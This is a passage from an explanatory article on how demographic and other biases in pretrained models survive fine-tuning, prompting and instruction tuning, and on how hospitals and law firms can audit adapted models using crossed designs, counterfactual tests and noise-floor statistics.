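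Adaptation can fill such gaps. Me-LLaMA 13B, a Llama 2 model trained further on hospital notes and other medical text, explained 84 of 100 abbreviations, while its base model explained 61. But the abbreviations came from the same hospital as some of those notes, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

### Why fine-tuning can leave a bias in place

It is harder to tell whether adaptation has removed an association already in the base model. Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, examined a version of BERT trained further on hospital notes. The notes use "refused" about twice as often for Black patients as for white patients, yet the model gave the word a lower probability for a Black woman than for a white man. Of 32 statistically significant associations in the model, 21 ran in the opposite direction to those in the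 notes.

Soetan concludes that the model itself generates most of the bias. But the associations could equally have come from the text BERT was first trained on, and the study did not test the original BERT to find out. If the direction in the model were unrelated to the direction in the notes, the two would still disagree on about 16 of the 32, and the 21 disagreements found are not clearly more than that.

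Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain with a very simple model how a base model's bias can survive fine-tuning. The following version uses invented numbers. Suppose a model looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays using two features. The first, x₁, is 1 if the lungs look cloudy and −1 if they look clear. The second, x₂, is 1 if the image has a certain printed mark and 0 if it doesn't. In the pretraining data, marked images mostly came from sick patients, and the model ended up with weights of 1 and 3:

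**score = 1 × x₁ + 3 × x₂**

A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−score), turns the score into a probability. A score of 0 becomes 50%, and higher scores become higher probabilities. Training then adjusts the weights using the gradient, which for each case is:

**gradient = (predicted probability − correct label) × (x₁, x₂)**

Each step moves the weights a little against the gradient. Now a hospital fine-tunes the model on its own X-rays, none of which has the mark. A sick patient has features (1, 0) and a label of 1. The score is 1, the predicted probability is 0.73, and the gradient is −0.27 × (1, 0), or (−0.27, 0). A healthy patient has features (−1, 0) and a label of 0. The score is −1, the probability is 0.27, and the gradient is 0.27 × (−1, 0), which is again (−0.27, 0).

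Both cases increase the first weight and neither changes the second, because the second part of the gradient is always the error multiplied by zero. The second weight would still be 3 after a million steps. If the first has risen to 2 when the hospital stops training, a healthy patient without the mark has a score of −2 and a predicted probability of 12%. If the hospital later buys a scanner that prints the mark, the same patient's score becomes −2 + 3 = 1, and the probability rises to 73%.

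The hospital couldn't have found this problem by testing on its own images, because none of them had the mark. A model trained from random weights wouldn't have had the problem. Training wouldn't have changed its second weight either, but that weight would have started near zero.

With more features, the same applies to combinations of them. Every update is a multiple of some training case, so fine-tuning can't change the model's response to any pattern that is unrelated (orthogonal) to all the training cases. Such patterns exist whenever there are fewer cases than features. If a hospital has 500 scans and the model has 2,048 features, fine-tuning leaves the model's response to at least 1,548 independent patterns unchanged.

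Many training programs include weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, regardless of the data. This is often too slow to remove an inherited bias. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay setting of 0.0005, 10,000 steps would only reduce a weight from 3 to 2.85.

Something similar can happen when a law firm fine-tunes a language model on its documents. The model stores a list of numbers for each word or piece of a word, and in many designs that list changes only when the word or piece appears in the input. If a surname or dialect word with its own list never appears in the firm's documents, fine-tuning leaves the list unchanged from pretraining.

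### How varied data can repair it

The remedy in this example is to include marked images and make sure the mark has nothing to do with the diagnosis. Suppose the hospital adds equal numbers of sick and healthy patients with the mark. With the original weights of 1 and 3, the model is right about the sick patients and badly wrong about the healthy ones:

| Marked patient | Features | Label | Score | Probability | Gradient for the second weight |
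|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | (1, 1) | 1 | 4 | 0.982 | −0.018 |
| Healthy | (−1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0.881 | +0.881 |

The average gradient is +0.43, so training lowers the second weight until it reaches zero, where the errors on sick and healthy patients cancel out. This is the idea behind rebalancing the adaptation data.

Adding marked images isn't enough. If every marked patient in the new data were sick, only the first row of the table would apply, and the second weight would rise above 3. This is a realistic risk because a hospital may use one scanner mainly for its sickest patients.

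### Tracing a yellow square

Salman and colleagues then tested whether real networks behave like this. They added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, left the labels unchanged, and pretrained a network on these images. The adaptation data contained no such squares, so an adapted network could only have learned to respond to them during pretraining. To measure that response, they added the square to test images and counted how many correct answers became wrong. The square might also cause errors by covering part of a picture, so they ran the same test on a network pretrained on unmarked images.

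After adaptation with frozen features, the networks pretrained on marked images made more of these errors on every target dataset tested. Full fine-tuning reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. The size of the effect after adaptation had no clear relation to how many pretraining images had the square, even though adding the square to more images made the base model more sensitive to it. A rare pattern in the pretraining data could therefore affect an adapted model as much as a common one.

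Salman and colleagues ran their main experiments on ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network. When they tried other architectures on one dataset, full fine-tuning protected against the bias better than it had with ResNet-18. With frozen features, the response to the square carried over in all of these architectures.

When the features are frozen, the final layer is new, so unlike in the simple example, it has no old weight for the mark. The bias can still pass through the features. If a feature responds to both fur and yellow squares, and the new layer uses it to recognise fur, a yellow square will affect the answer too.

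This would also explain what happened when the researchers put yellow squares on adaptation images at random across all classes. Full fine-tuning removed the bias, as expected from the simple example, but some of it remained when the features were frozen. The new layer can only give the whole feature more or less weight, and giving it less loses useful information about fur.

### People, age and tennis balls

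Yellow squares are artificial, so Salman and colleagues also tested patterns that occur naturally in photographs. In one experiment, they pretrained a network to tell dogs from cats, using pictures in which people often appeared with dogs but never with cats. They then adapted it using 485 pictures of each animal, none of which included people. When a person was in the picture, the adapted network was still more likely to answer "dog" than one whose pretraining images contained no people.

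In the other experiment, networks judged whether a face was young or old. The biased pretraining set had 4,000 young women and 1,000 young men, and 4,000 old men and 1,000 old women. A comparison set had 2,500 of each. After adaptation on 10,000 faces of women, half young and half old, the network pretrained on the biased set still tended to label men as old and women as young. It also remained more sensitive to gender than the comparison network when the adaptation data had 2,500 faces of each kind, even with full fine-tuning.

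That last result seems to contradict the simple example, in which balanced data drove the unwanted weight to zero. One likely reason is that a model's weights change more slowly once it gets its training cases right. Suppose the first weight had already risen to 6 when training on the marked patients began. The marked healthy patient would have a score of −6 + 3 = −3 and a probability of 5%, so the model would be correct despite the bias. The average gradient for the second weight would be about 0.024, some 18 times smaller than before. A large network can fit its training faces almost perfectly, and the small gradients that remain then do little to remove an inherited bias. Gender is also harder to isolate than a square because it is visible in many parts of a face, some of which help in judging age. Salman and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

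In these experiments, Salman and colleagues had deliberately made the pretraining data more biased, but their last test used ordinary ImageNet. A network trained on ImageNet tends to classify images with a yellow circle as tennis balls and images with a mesh pattern as chain-link fences. The researchers adapted such a network to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes that include neither tennis balls nor fences, and then drew yellow circles or mesh over the test images. The adapted network's predictions skewed heavily towards particular classes, while a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 still spread its predictions almost evenly.

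This experiment is the most useful for someone adapting a public model, because the network trained from scratch shows that the adaptation data didn't cause the skew. The skew appeared even though CIFAR-10 is fairly large, with 50,000 training images. The pattern was the same on other datasets, including photographs of birds, flowers and food.

| Pattern learned in pretraining | Adaptation data | Still there with frozen features? | Still there after full fine-tuning? |
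|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | No squares | Yes | Yes, but weaker |
| Yellow square | Squares at random in all classes | Yes | No |
| People with dogs | No people | Yes | Yes |
| Older men, younger women | Women only, balanced by age | Yes | Yes |
| Older men, younger women | Men and women, balanced by age | Yes | Yes |
| Yellow circles, mesh (ordinary ImageNet) | No tennis balls or fences | Yes | Yes |

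Full fine-tuning is the safer of the two methods on this evidence, but only full fine-tuning on varied adaptation data removed a bias completely, and only for the easiest pattern. Other kinds of model may behave differently. For example, *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) found no consistent link between bias before and after adaptation in 29 versions of CLIP, which matches images with text.

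### Text in the corner of an X-ray

None of the networks in Salman's experiments processed medical images. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, looked for a similar bias in a transformer pretrained on ImageNet. Transformers contain many attention heads, small units that each determine how much the network draws on different parts of an image. The researchers ran 200 chest X-rays through the network, and in 123 of them, one of its 144 heads concentrated on the top-left corner, where hospitals often print text. When they replaced the corner with realistic-looking background, attention to it fell in 158 of the 200 images.

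They then fine-tuned all the layers on X-rays, and the head still concentrated on the corner in 121 of the 123 images. In another run they fine-tuned only the last two of the 12 layers, and the head concentrated there in 122. The second result is very weak evidence that this behavior survives fine-tuning, because the head is in an earlier layer that this kind of fine-tuning can't change.

The first result is better evidence that a bias learned from everyday photographs can survive training on medical images, but it doesn't establish that the bias harms anyone. The researchers switched off the same head in another network already fine-tuned to make diagnoses from X-rays, and 5% of the diagnoses changed. The changes were no more common among images where the head had focused on the corner than among the others. Switching off three suspect heads changed 10% of the diagnoses, again with no difference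 between the two sets of images.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that the network must have copied the information about the text into other heads. The text could just as easily have had little influence on the diagnosis in the first place. They had already erased the corner text to see where the network's attention went, so they could have tested this more directly by comparing the diagnoses before and after the erasure.

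## Separating inherited bias from bias in the adaptation data

A hospital that finds a subgroup gap in its adapted model can switch to another base model or change the adaptation data, perhaps by collecting more cases from that subgroup or correcting biased labels. Either can take months, and the wrong choice leaves the gap about as large as before. Knowing the source of the bias also helps the hospital find other affected systems, since bias from the base model may affect every other system built on that model, and bias from the data may affect anything else trained on the same records.

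Testing a model before and after fine-tuning isn't enough to show whether its remaining bias was inherited or learned from the adaptation data. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, had language models rate how urgently children in an emergency department needed care. They then added one detail that shouldn't matter, such as the family's insurance or need for an interpreter. Qwen2.5-7B changed its rating in 16.02% of these tests before fine-tuning on triage cases and in 5.27% afterwards. The remaining bias could be inherited from the base model or learned from the nurses' ratings in the fine-tuning data, and testing one base model with one dataset can't distinguish the two. Soetan's audit of ClinicalBERT had a similar problem because it didn't include the original BERT.

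### The crossed design

The remedy is to vary both things at once. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes two base models, A and B, on each of two datasets, X and Y, and measures the subgroup gap of all four results on the same test patients. These gaps are invented and in percentage points:

| | Dataset X | Dataset Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Base model B | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
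| Average | 4 | 3 | |

**effect of the base model = 5.5 − 1.5 = 4 points**

**effect of the data = 4 − 3 = 1 point**

If the hospital now uses base model A with adaptation data X, replacing the base model would cut the gap from 6 points to 2, while replacing the data would cut it only to 5.

The two effects simply add up here, because changing the data makes the same difference to both models. They may not. Suppose A with Y had a gap of 1 instead of 5:

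| | Dataset X | Dataset Y |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 6 | 1 |
| Base model B | 2 | 1 |

**interaction = (6 − 1) − (2 − 1) = 4 points**

Going by the averages, the base model would now account for 2 points and the data for 3, but those figures describe none of the four models well. The gap is large only when A is adapted on X, and changing either one removes most of it. This could happen if A had learned to respond to a printed mark on X-rays and only Y had enough varied images with the mark to correct it.

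Each combination needs several seeds. If the gap varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, three seeds per combination (12 runs) give each of the two main effects a standard error of about 0.9 points. That is enough to establish a 4-point effect, but a 1-point effect would need about nine seeds per combination. The interaction has twice the standard error of the main effects, so an experiment can establish the base model's effect and still miss an interaction of 2 or 3 points.

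The design also detects only differences. If A and B learned the same stereotype from the same web pages, the base-model effect will be zero even though both models are biased. Similarly, the dataset effect will miss habits shared by the doctors who labelled X and Y, so the two datasets should differ in whatever the hospital suspects. The base-model effect also includes everything that differs between A and B, such as size, architecture and pretraining data. For a small model, the hospital can add a third row that starts from random weights and therefore has no inherited bias.

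### The bias transfer hypothesis

Researchers disagree about which source usually matters more. The bias transfer hypothesis is that stereotypes learned in pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour on particular tasks after fine-tuning. Steed, Panda and colleagues tested it in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022) using RoBERTa, a 125-million-weight model similar to BERT.

The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on two tasks. In the first, the model predicted a person's occupation from 28 options, using a dataset of over 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. The researchers compared how often it correctly identified, say, surgeons whose biographies had originally used "she" and surgeons whose biographies had used "he". In the second task, the model flagged toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia discussion pages. The researchers measured bias here as the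 model's tendency to flag harmless comments that mentioned one of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

Steed and colleagues changed the base model before fine-tuning and found that this mostly didn't change the bias afterwards. They applied a method that removes gender associations from the model's representations of words, at up to 50 times its normal strength, and the pattern of bias across occupations still correlated at 0.96 with the original. The model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon described as "he" as one described as "she". Even a network that started from random weights developed a similar pattern, which correlated at 0.93 for occupations and 0.64 for identity terms.

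They then used regression to see what predicted the final bias. One predictor was the base model's own bias about each occupation or term. The other was a simple statistic from the adaptation data, either the share of an occupation's biographies that used "she" or the share of a term's mentions that were toxic. These are the results for the unmodified pretrained model:

| | Occupations | Toxic comments |
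|---|---|---|
| Variation explained by base-model bias alone | 3% | 7% |
| Variation explained with the data statistic added | 50% | 29% |
| Coefficient for base-model bias | −0.068 | 0.568 |
| Coefficient for the data statistic | 0.485 | 0.657 |

For occupations, the adaptation data clearly predict the final bias better than the base model's bias does, and the base model's coefficient even has the wrong sign. The toxicity results are less clear than the paper's conclusion suggests. Adding the data statistic to the regression only changed the base model's coefficient from 0.569 to 0.568, so the data didn't account for its effect.

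The random-weights result shows that the adaptation data can produce the bias on its own, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from the base model. If both sources carry the same association, removing one will change little.

### What happened when the data changed

Steed and colleagues also edited the adaptation data. Dropping biographies until every occupation had equal numbers of "she" and "he" made almost no difference to the pretrained model's bias (a correlation of 0.94 with the original pattern). For the toxicity task, they used a crossed design, training models from both pretrained and random weights, with and without the comments that mentioned an identity term. The table shows how closely each model's bias matched that of the pretrained model trained on all the comments.

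| Starting weights | All comments | No comments mentioning the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1 (by definition) | 0.93 |
| Random | 0.64 | 0.09 |

Removing the comments eliminated the pattern in the network with random weights but hardly changed it in the pretrained one, which labelled the word "gay" on its own as toxic. The fine-tuning data no longer contained the word, so the pretrained model must have inherited the association. Some of the drop to 0.09 in the network with random weights may be noise, because that network was much less accurate even with all the comments (67.4%, compared with 94.3% for the pretrained one). Even so, this work contains a strong example of bias transferring, although later researchers often cite it as evidence that bias doesn't transfer.

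In experiments by Salman and colleagues, fine-tuning failed to remove responses to patterns missing from the adaptation data. A hospital that deletes every mention of ethnicity from its notes may remove the only material that could have corrected the base model.

### What a high correlation hides

Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so more of the base model's bias should survive it. Sivakumar and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.94 between gender bias before and after prompting, using 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. On a different set of questions, the correlations were at least 0.98 for age and socioeconomic status, but weaker for religion (at least 0.69), sexual orientation (at least 0.47) and nationality (at least 0.42).

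A correlation measures whether the pattern of bias across occupations is the same, not how large the bias is. Suppose a model leans towards men by 40 points for carpenters and 10 for cooks, and towards women by 20 for nurses. If prompting halves all three, the correlation between the scores before and after is 1. It is also 1 if prompting shifts every occupation 10 points further towards men. This is how the average bias of Llama 3 70B could fall by more than half while its pattern persisted.

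Part of that fall may come from the form of the question. The prompted models could answer "Unknown", which is the right answer when a sentence doesn't settle whom the pronoun refers to. On such sentences, the 70B model's bias fell from 38.37% to 17.09%. But the smaller Llama 3 8B had the same option and its bias rose slightly, from 46.01% to 48.69%, so offering the option isn't enough. (The paper prints identical results for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B when prompted without examples, so one set is probably a copying error.)

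To test whether the base model's bias causes the bias after prompting, someone would have to change the bias in the weights and keep the prompt fixed. Sivakumar and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the weights fixed and trying prompts meant to reduce bias. These are results for Llama 3 8B:

| Prompt | Average bias | Correlation with bias before prompting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 27.8% | 0.98 | 94.9% |
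| Request to promote gender equality | 25.8% | 0.96 | 94.2% |
| Model explains possible stereotypes first | 29.0% | 0.97 | 94.0% |
| Neutral placeholders first, then the real terms | 5.7% | 0.69 | 90.3% |
| Statement that most people in each job are of the less typical gender | 9.3% | −0.47 | 96.0% |

Asking the models to be fair had very little effect. Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues also asked them to be sexist in an earlier version of the work, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024). Llama 3 8B's bias rose only to 32.8%, and the correlation stayed at 0.92 or higher across all four models whether the prompt asked for fairness or sexism.

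The last two prompts in the table worked much better on this model, but the negative correlation in the last row means that many occupations now leaned the other way, which is a different bias. Neither method worked on every model. With placeholders first, the correlation stayed at 0.93 for Falcon 40B and 0.95 for Mistral 7B. A stronger version of the false statement, about all people in each job, reversed the pattern in three models but left Falcon's correlation at 0.87.

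Examples in a prompt act much like adaptation data. Llama 3 8B had an average bias of 30.6% when given 100 examples that followed gender stereotypes, and 20.6% when given 100 that went against them. In both cases, the pattern of bias across occupations had a correlation above 0.9 with the original pattern. So the examples changed how strongly the model expressed its bias much more than they changed which occupations it was biased about.

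### Swapping instruction data between models

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned each of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on both Tulu-2 and Flan, which are collections of instructions with answers. They used three seeds for each combination and scored the 12 resulting models on 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. For example, a model shows the framing effect when it prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate.

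Each score, between −1 and 1, compares a model's answers to a neutral question and to the same question with something added to trigger the bias. A model's 32 scores form a list, and the researchers measured the distances between these lists. They then asked whether the models grouped better by base model or by instruction data, using the silhouette score:

**silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)**

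A model's silhouette score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance from the other models in its group and b is its average distance from the models in the other group. The average score over all models is close to 1 if the groups are tight and far apart, and around 0 if they overlap.

| Grouped by | Silhouette | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
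| Base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Nothing (random groups) | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

The base model mattered more than the instruction data, and the grouping by base model was statistically significant, but its score of 0.104 is low. Models with the same base were only about 11% closer together than models with different ones, so much of the variation came from other sources, including the seeds. Itzhak and colleagues' description, "mainly shaped by pretraining", is therefore a little strong.

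Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Before fine-tuning, the OLMo and T5 base models showed little of it on valid arguments, scoring 0.04 and −0.03. The developers' fine-tuned versions scored −0.32 and 0.50, respectively. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, most models kept the direction of bias associated with their base model. A base model can therefore show little bias when tested and still determine which bias appears after adaptation.

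The experiment used only two base models, and they differ in architecture as well as pretraining data. The researchers also used low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small set of added ones. This probably increases the base model's influence on the results. Their fine-tuned models correlated only moderately with the developers' versions across the biases (0.49 and 0.59). The researchers found the same grouping in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fully fine-tuned, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation, but nobody had controlled how those models were trained. Few of the 32 biases concern demographic groups, and a model's susceptibility to framing is weak evidence of whether it misses more diagnoses in women.

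### Demographic bias at each stage of training

Work from 2026 that tracks demographic bias through training has produced mixed results. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested over 780 checkpoints by comparing the probabilities they assigned to stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. In OLMo 2 1B, most of the bias appeared in the first 7% of pretraining, and the overall level then stayed fairly stable, even through alignment training.

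Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found a larger change when they had OLMo 3 write stories about workers whose gender the prompt didn't specify. Fine-tuning on instructions multiplied the odds that the worker was a woman by 2.31, and by the end of training the odds were 3.14 times those of the base model. If half the base model's workers had been women, 76% would have been women by the end. As in the prompting experiments, the overall level changed, but the base model's stereotypes about which jobs are more female persisted.

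The instruction data don't obviously explain the shift. They contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones and associated most of the 15 occupations mainly with men. A team that had checked how the data portrayed each occupation would probably have expected a shift towards men.

Alignment training can also add a bias. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten models from different developers before and after this training by having them choose between pairs of job applicants. After the training, the models were 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, a shift seen in eight of the ten. In OLMo, whose developer publishes the intermediate versions, the shift came from fine-tuning on example answers. *Value Drifts* (2025) similarly found that this fine-tuning largely sets the opinions a model expresses, and that commonly used preference training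 then changes them little.

When a hospital or law firm adapts an instruction-tuned model, it inherits any bias the developer added in fine-tuning, as well as any bias from web text.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers adapted their models. Prompting doesn't change any weights, and LoRA trains new weights without changing the pretrained ones. Steed and colleagues fine-tuned every weight on hundreds of thousands of examples that bore directly on the association they measured. This setup most favored the influence of the adaptation data, which did dominate until the researchers removed the relevant comments. General instruction data probably contain little about most of the biases that Itzhak and colleagues tested. The base model seems to matter most when the adaptation data contain little about the bias being measured. The shift that Gadhia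 and colleagues found doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because the model changed even though the data had only slightly more female words than male ones.

The type of model may also matter. RoBERTa is a small model that fills in missing words, while the other experiments mostly used generative models with billions of weights. Nobody has varied only the type of model, so its effect is unknown. The failure with RoBERTa isn't a general rule, though. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) found that reducing gender bias in three newer language models made most later decisions fairer, even after fine-tuning.

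The choice of measure can change whether the base model or the adaptation data appears to have more influence, even within a single experiment. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026), which isn't about bias, describes a crossed experiment in which researchers fine-tuned several image generators on photographs and on cartoon illustrations. With one way of describing the images, the base model accounted for 61% of the variation in the outputs and the training set for 24%; with another, the figures were 24% and 57%. Neither result is wrong, because the two methods capture different properties of an image. A hospital running a crossed experiment should therefore measure the gap it cares about, such as a gap in missed diagnoses, rather than use a general stereotype test.

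None of these crossed experiments used medical or legal data. On present evidence, a team that has fully fine-tuned a classifier on many varied cases should suspect its fine-tuning data first, while a team that prompts a model, or has few cases from the affected group, should suspect the base model.

### When the pretraining data are secret

A team can run the crossed design without seeing any pretraining data, as long as it has a second base model and permission to fine-tune both. It can also follow Steed and colleagues by removing every case that could teach the suspected association from the adaptation data, then training one version on what remains. If the gap persists on an unchanged test set, the base model is the likely source. If the gap disappears, the removed cases were necessary for it, though the base model may still have made it worse.

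If a developer has released a model both before and after instruction tuning, the team can adapt both versions. A gap that appears only with the instruction-tuned version probably comes from the developer's fine-tuning, and another instruction-tuned version of the same base model might avoid it.

A law firm that can only send prompts to a vendor's model can still test each of two models with each of two sets of examples. It should keep the wording the same across models and repeat each prompt to see how often the answer changes by chance. The test measures the effects of the model and the examples, both of which the firm can choose. It can't show whether a bias came from pretraining or from the vendor's later training, but the firm can't change either.

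Finding the same gap in two vendors' models isn't evidence that the firm's examples caused it. Bone and colleagues note that most leading models learn from the same large public sources, such as the web archive Common Crawl, so both models may have learned the same bias there. A better second model would be one trained on different sources, or a small one trained only on legal text.

Open models such as OLMo let researchers search the training text directly, but they are a poor guide to what a closed model has learned. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data. Removing Reddit text reduced gender bias on both of their tests, but it raised racial bias on one and lowered it on the other. Ten models trained on the same data with different random seeds varied by 3.9 points in overall bias on one test, and by 19.4 points in bias about physical appearance.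 A small number of test sentences may account for some of that spread. But a difference between base models A and B may also be partly due to chance in their training runs, which searching the pretraining text would not reveal.

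## Auditing language models for clinical use

Counterfactual tests change only the patient's identity and compare the model's answers. They need no access to the model's weights or training data, so a hospital can use them to audit any language model it can send prompts to. It should run them with the prompt and settings that its doctors will use.

### Decisions and cases

A hospital should start its audit with decisions that could harm a patient, such as how urgent a case is, whether to order a scan or whether to offer an opioid. Each decision needs clear criteria. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) had six models make six decisions about invented patients. In three of the models, the least stable decision was whether to be cautious about prescribing controlled drugs, possibly because the prompt didn't define caution.

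Each case also has to require the model to make a judgment. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, first wrote cases that included the patient's own pain rating, such as 9 out of 10. When they asked four models to rate the pain, two copied the number every time and the other two copied it in 61% and 83% of answers. Those cases could hardly have revealed a bias, so the researchers replaced the rating with behaviour, such as pacing or guarding a leg.

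### Differences that medicine justifies

Because a patient's sex can legitimately change a diagnosis, doctors should list the acceptable differences, and their direction, before anyone sees the results. Bellibatlu and colleagues keep such a list and exclude the listed combinations from any claim of bias. Auditors can also leave such cases out. *Coding Inequity*, an audit of GPT-4 by Zack, Lehman and colleagues (preprint 2023; *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2024), left out lower abdominal pain.

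Ancestry is harder to handle because it can be relevant to a diagnosis. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common in women and in people of African ancestry, so a model can reasonably consider it sooner for a Black woman. But when Zack and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe 50 patients with sarcoidosis, it made 49 of them Black women. This exaggerates a real difference, and a doctor who relied on it might miss the disease in other patients. An audit should therefore check whether both the direction and the size of a difference fit the medical evidence.

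Following established practice doesn't always justify a model's output. Hospitals long used a formula for kidney function that adjusted for race, which contributed to underdiagnosis of kidney disease in Black patients. *A Health System Framework for Addressing Structural Racism* reports that the US hospital group Mass General Brigham reclassified one in three Black patients after dropping the adjustment. A model that learned the old formula from medical text would reproduce the text accurately but still assess the patient incorrectly.

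### Labels, names and seeds

Auditors can state a patient's identity with a label, such as "a 38-year-old Black woman", or imply it with a name. Developers train models to respond carefully when a prompt mentions race, so a label may hide a bias that a name would reveal. But a name also suggests age, class and region, so a model may respond to a particular name for reasons unrelated to race.

Young and Matthews used two names per group in their audit. When only the names differed, the model Gemma 3 12B rated every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's, but nearly all of the difference came from one name, Greg Baker. On a scale from 0 to 10, the model rated other patients' pain 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If Greg Baker had been the only white man, the audit would have seemed to show a bias against white men. The differences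 are tiny, and Young and Matthews didn't test them formally, but they are a good reason to use several names per group, including the reference group.

Language models generate text partly at random, and a seed can fix the random choices. Using the same seed for both versions of a case removes some of the chance variation, if the system applies the seed. In Young and Matthews's larger study, setting a seed made no difference for 11 of the 22 model configurations that accepted one.

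Comparisons that share a seed can also be misleading. When Gemma 3 12B was given an identical case with two different seeds, its decision about strong opioids changed 17.9% of the time. When the patient's identity changed but the seed stayed the same, the decision changed only 5.7% of the time. The lower rate doesn't show that identity had no effect, because sharing the seed removed much of the noise. The figure to compare with 17.9% is 19.3%, the rate at which the decision changed when both the identity and the seed were different.

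### The noise floor

The noise floor is how often a model changes its answer when the same prompt is run again. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 16 cases ten times each through their main model, which gives 45 pairs of runs per case. Across six decisions per case, the paired answers differed in 374 of 4,320 comparisons, or 8.7%.

Suppose a hospital changes the patient's race and finds that 12% of this model's answers change. The noise floor accounts for 8.7 points, which leaves 3.3 points to explain. But 3.3 points is not the size of the bias. For a yes-or-no decision, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that:

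**expected change rate = average noise floor of the two versions + (shift in the probability of "yes")²**

The remaining 3.3 points could mean that race moved the probability of "yes" by about 18 points in every case, since the square root of 0.033 is about 0.18. They could also mean that race moved it from 0% to 100% in one case in 30 and had no effect on the rest. Small effects almost disappear in this measure, because a shift of 5 points adds only 0.25 points to the change rate. A change rate close to the noise floor is therefore weak evidence of fairness.

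The noise floor also differs between decisions, so the same 12% can mean very different things:

| Decision | Noise floor | Left to explain from 12% | Typical shift implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the patient to intensive care | 2.2% | 9.8 points | 31 points |
| All six decisions together | 8.7% | 3.3 points | 18 points |
| Caution about controlled drugs | 17.9% | Nothing | Can't be estimated |

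These floors are uncertain because they come from only 16 cases. The 95% interval for the overall figure runs from 5.6% to 11.7%, so the part left to explain could be as little as 0.3 percentage points. Floors from other models can't be used instead, because they ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across the six models, and neither size nor vendor explained the ranking.

The hospital has to measure the noise floor, the rate at which repeated runs on the same prompt give different answers, for both versions of the patient. If a model admits a white patient 50% of the time and an otherwise identical Black patient 90% of the time, its answers will differ in 50% of pairs. The white patient's noise floor is also 50%, so a comparison with that floor alone would miss the 40-point difference in admission rates. The Black patient's floor is 18%, so the average of the two floors is 34%. The pairs differ 16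 percentage points more often than that average, and this excess of 0.16 is the square of the 0.4 difference in admission rates.

Audit results also depend on settings such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. At temperature 0, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer never changed their answers, but a model on a company's servers changed its answers in 2.3% of comparisons. Lowering the temperature only for the audit would test a system that doctors won't use. If changing a patient's race raises the probability of admission from 45% to 55%, a model that always picks the more likely answer goes from never admitting the patient to always admitting them.

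### Direction, multiple comparisons and sample size

The rate at which decisions change doesn't show which group is disadvantaged. Suppose the hospital runs 1,000 cases once in each version and the decision to offer an opioid changes in 120 of them. If Black patients lose the offer in 60 cases and gain it in 60, there is no net disadvantage, but if they lose it in 78 and gain it in 42, the net loss is 3.6 percentage points. McNemar's test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven, which here is about 1 in 1,000. The test needs only one run per version, but it can miss biases that favor different groups in different cases.

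Most audits test several groups and decisions. At the usual 5% threshold, about one in 20 comparisons will look significant even if the model ignores identity, so researchers correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each comparison. Young and Matthews compared seven identities with a white man, so their strongest result needed a p-value below 0.05/7, or about 0.7%.

The first study had six cases, too few to pass that threshold if the case is the unit of analysis. Each case can favour either patient, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns. Even if all six point the same way, the two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 3.1%. Passing requires at least nine cases (2/512, or 0.4%). Repeating the same six doesn't help, because extra runs give no information about other cases. The second study added 50 cases that a doctor wrote for *Q-Pain*, a public test of bias in pain treatment.

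The report should also state the smallest difference the audit could probably have detected. For an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance threshold, this is about 2.8 times the standard error. In the invented example, the standard error is √120/1,000, or 1.1 points, so the smallest detectable net difference is about 3 points. With 100 cases and 12 changes, it is about 10 points. Correcting for seven comparisons raises these figures to roughly 4 and 12 points.

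### Evidence of bias in older models

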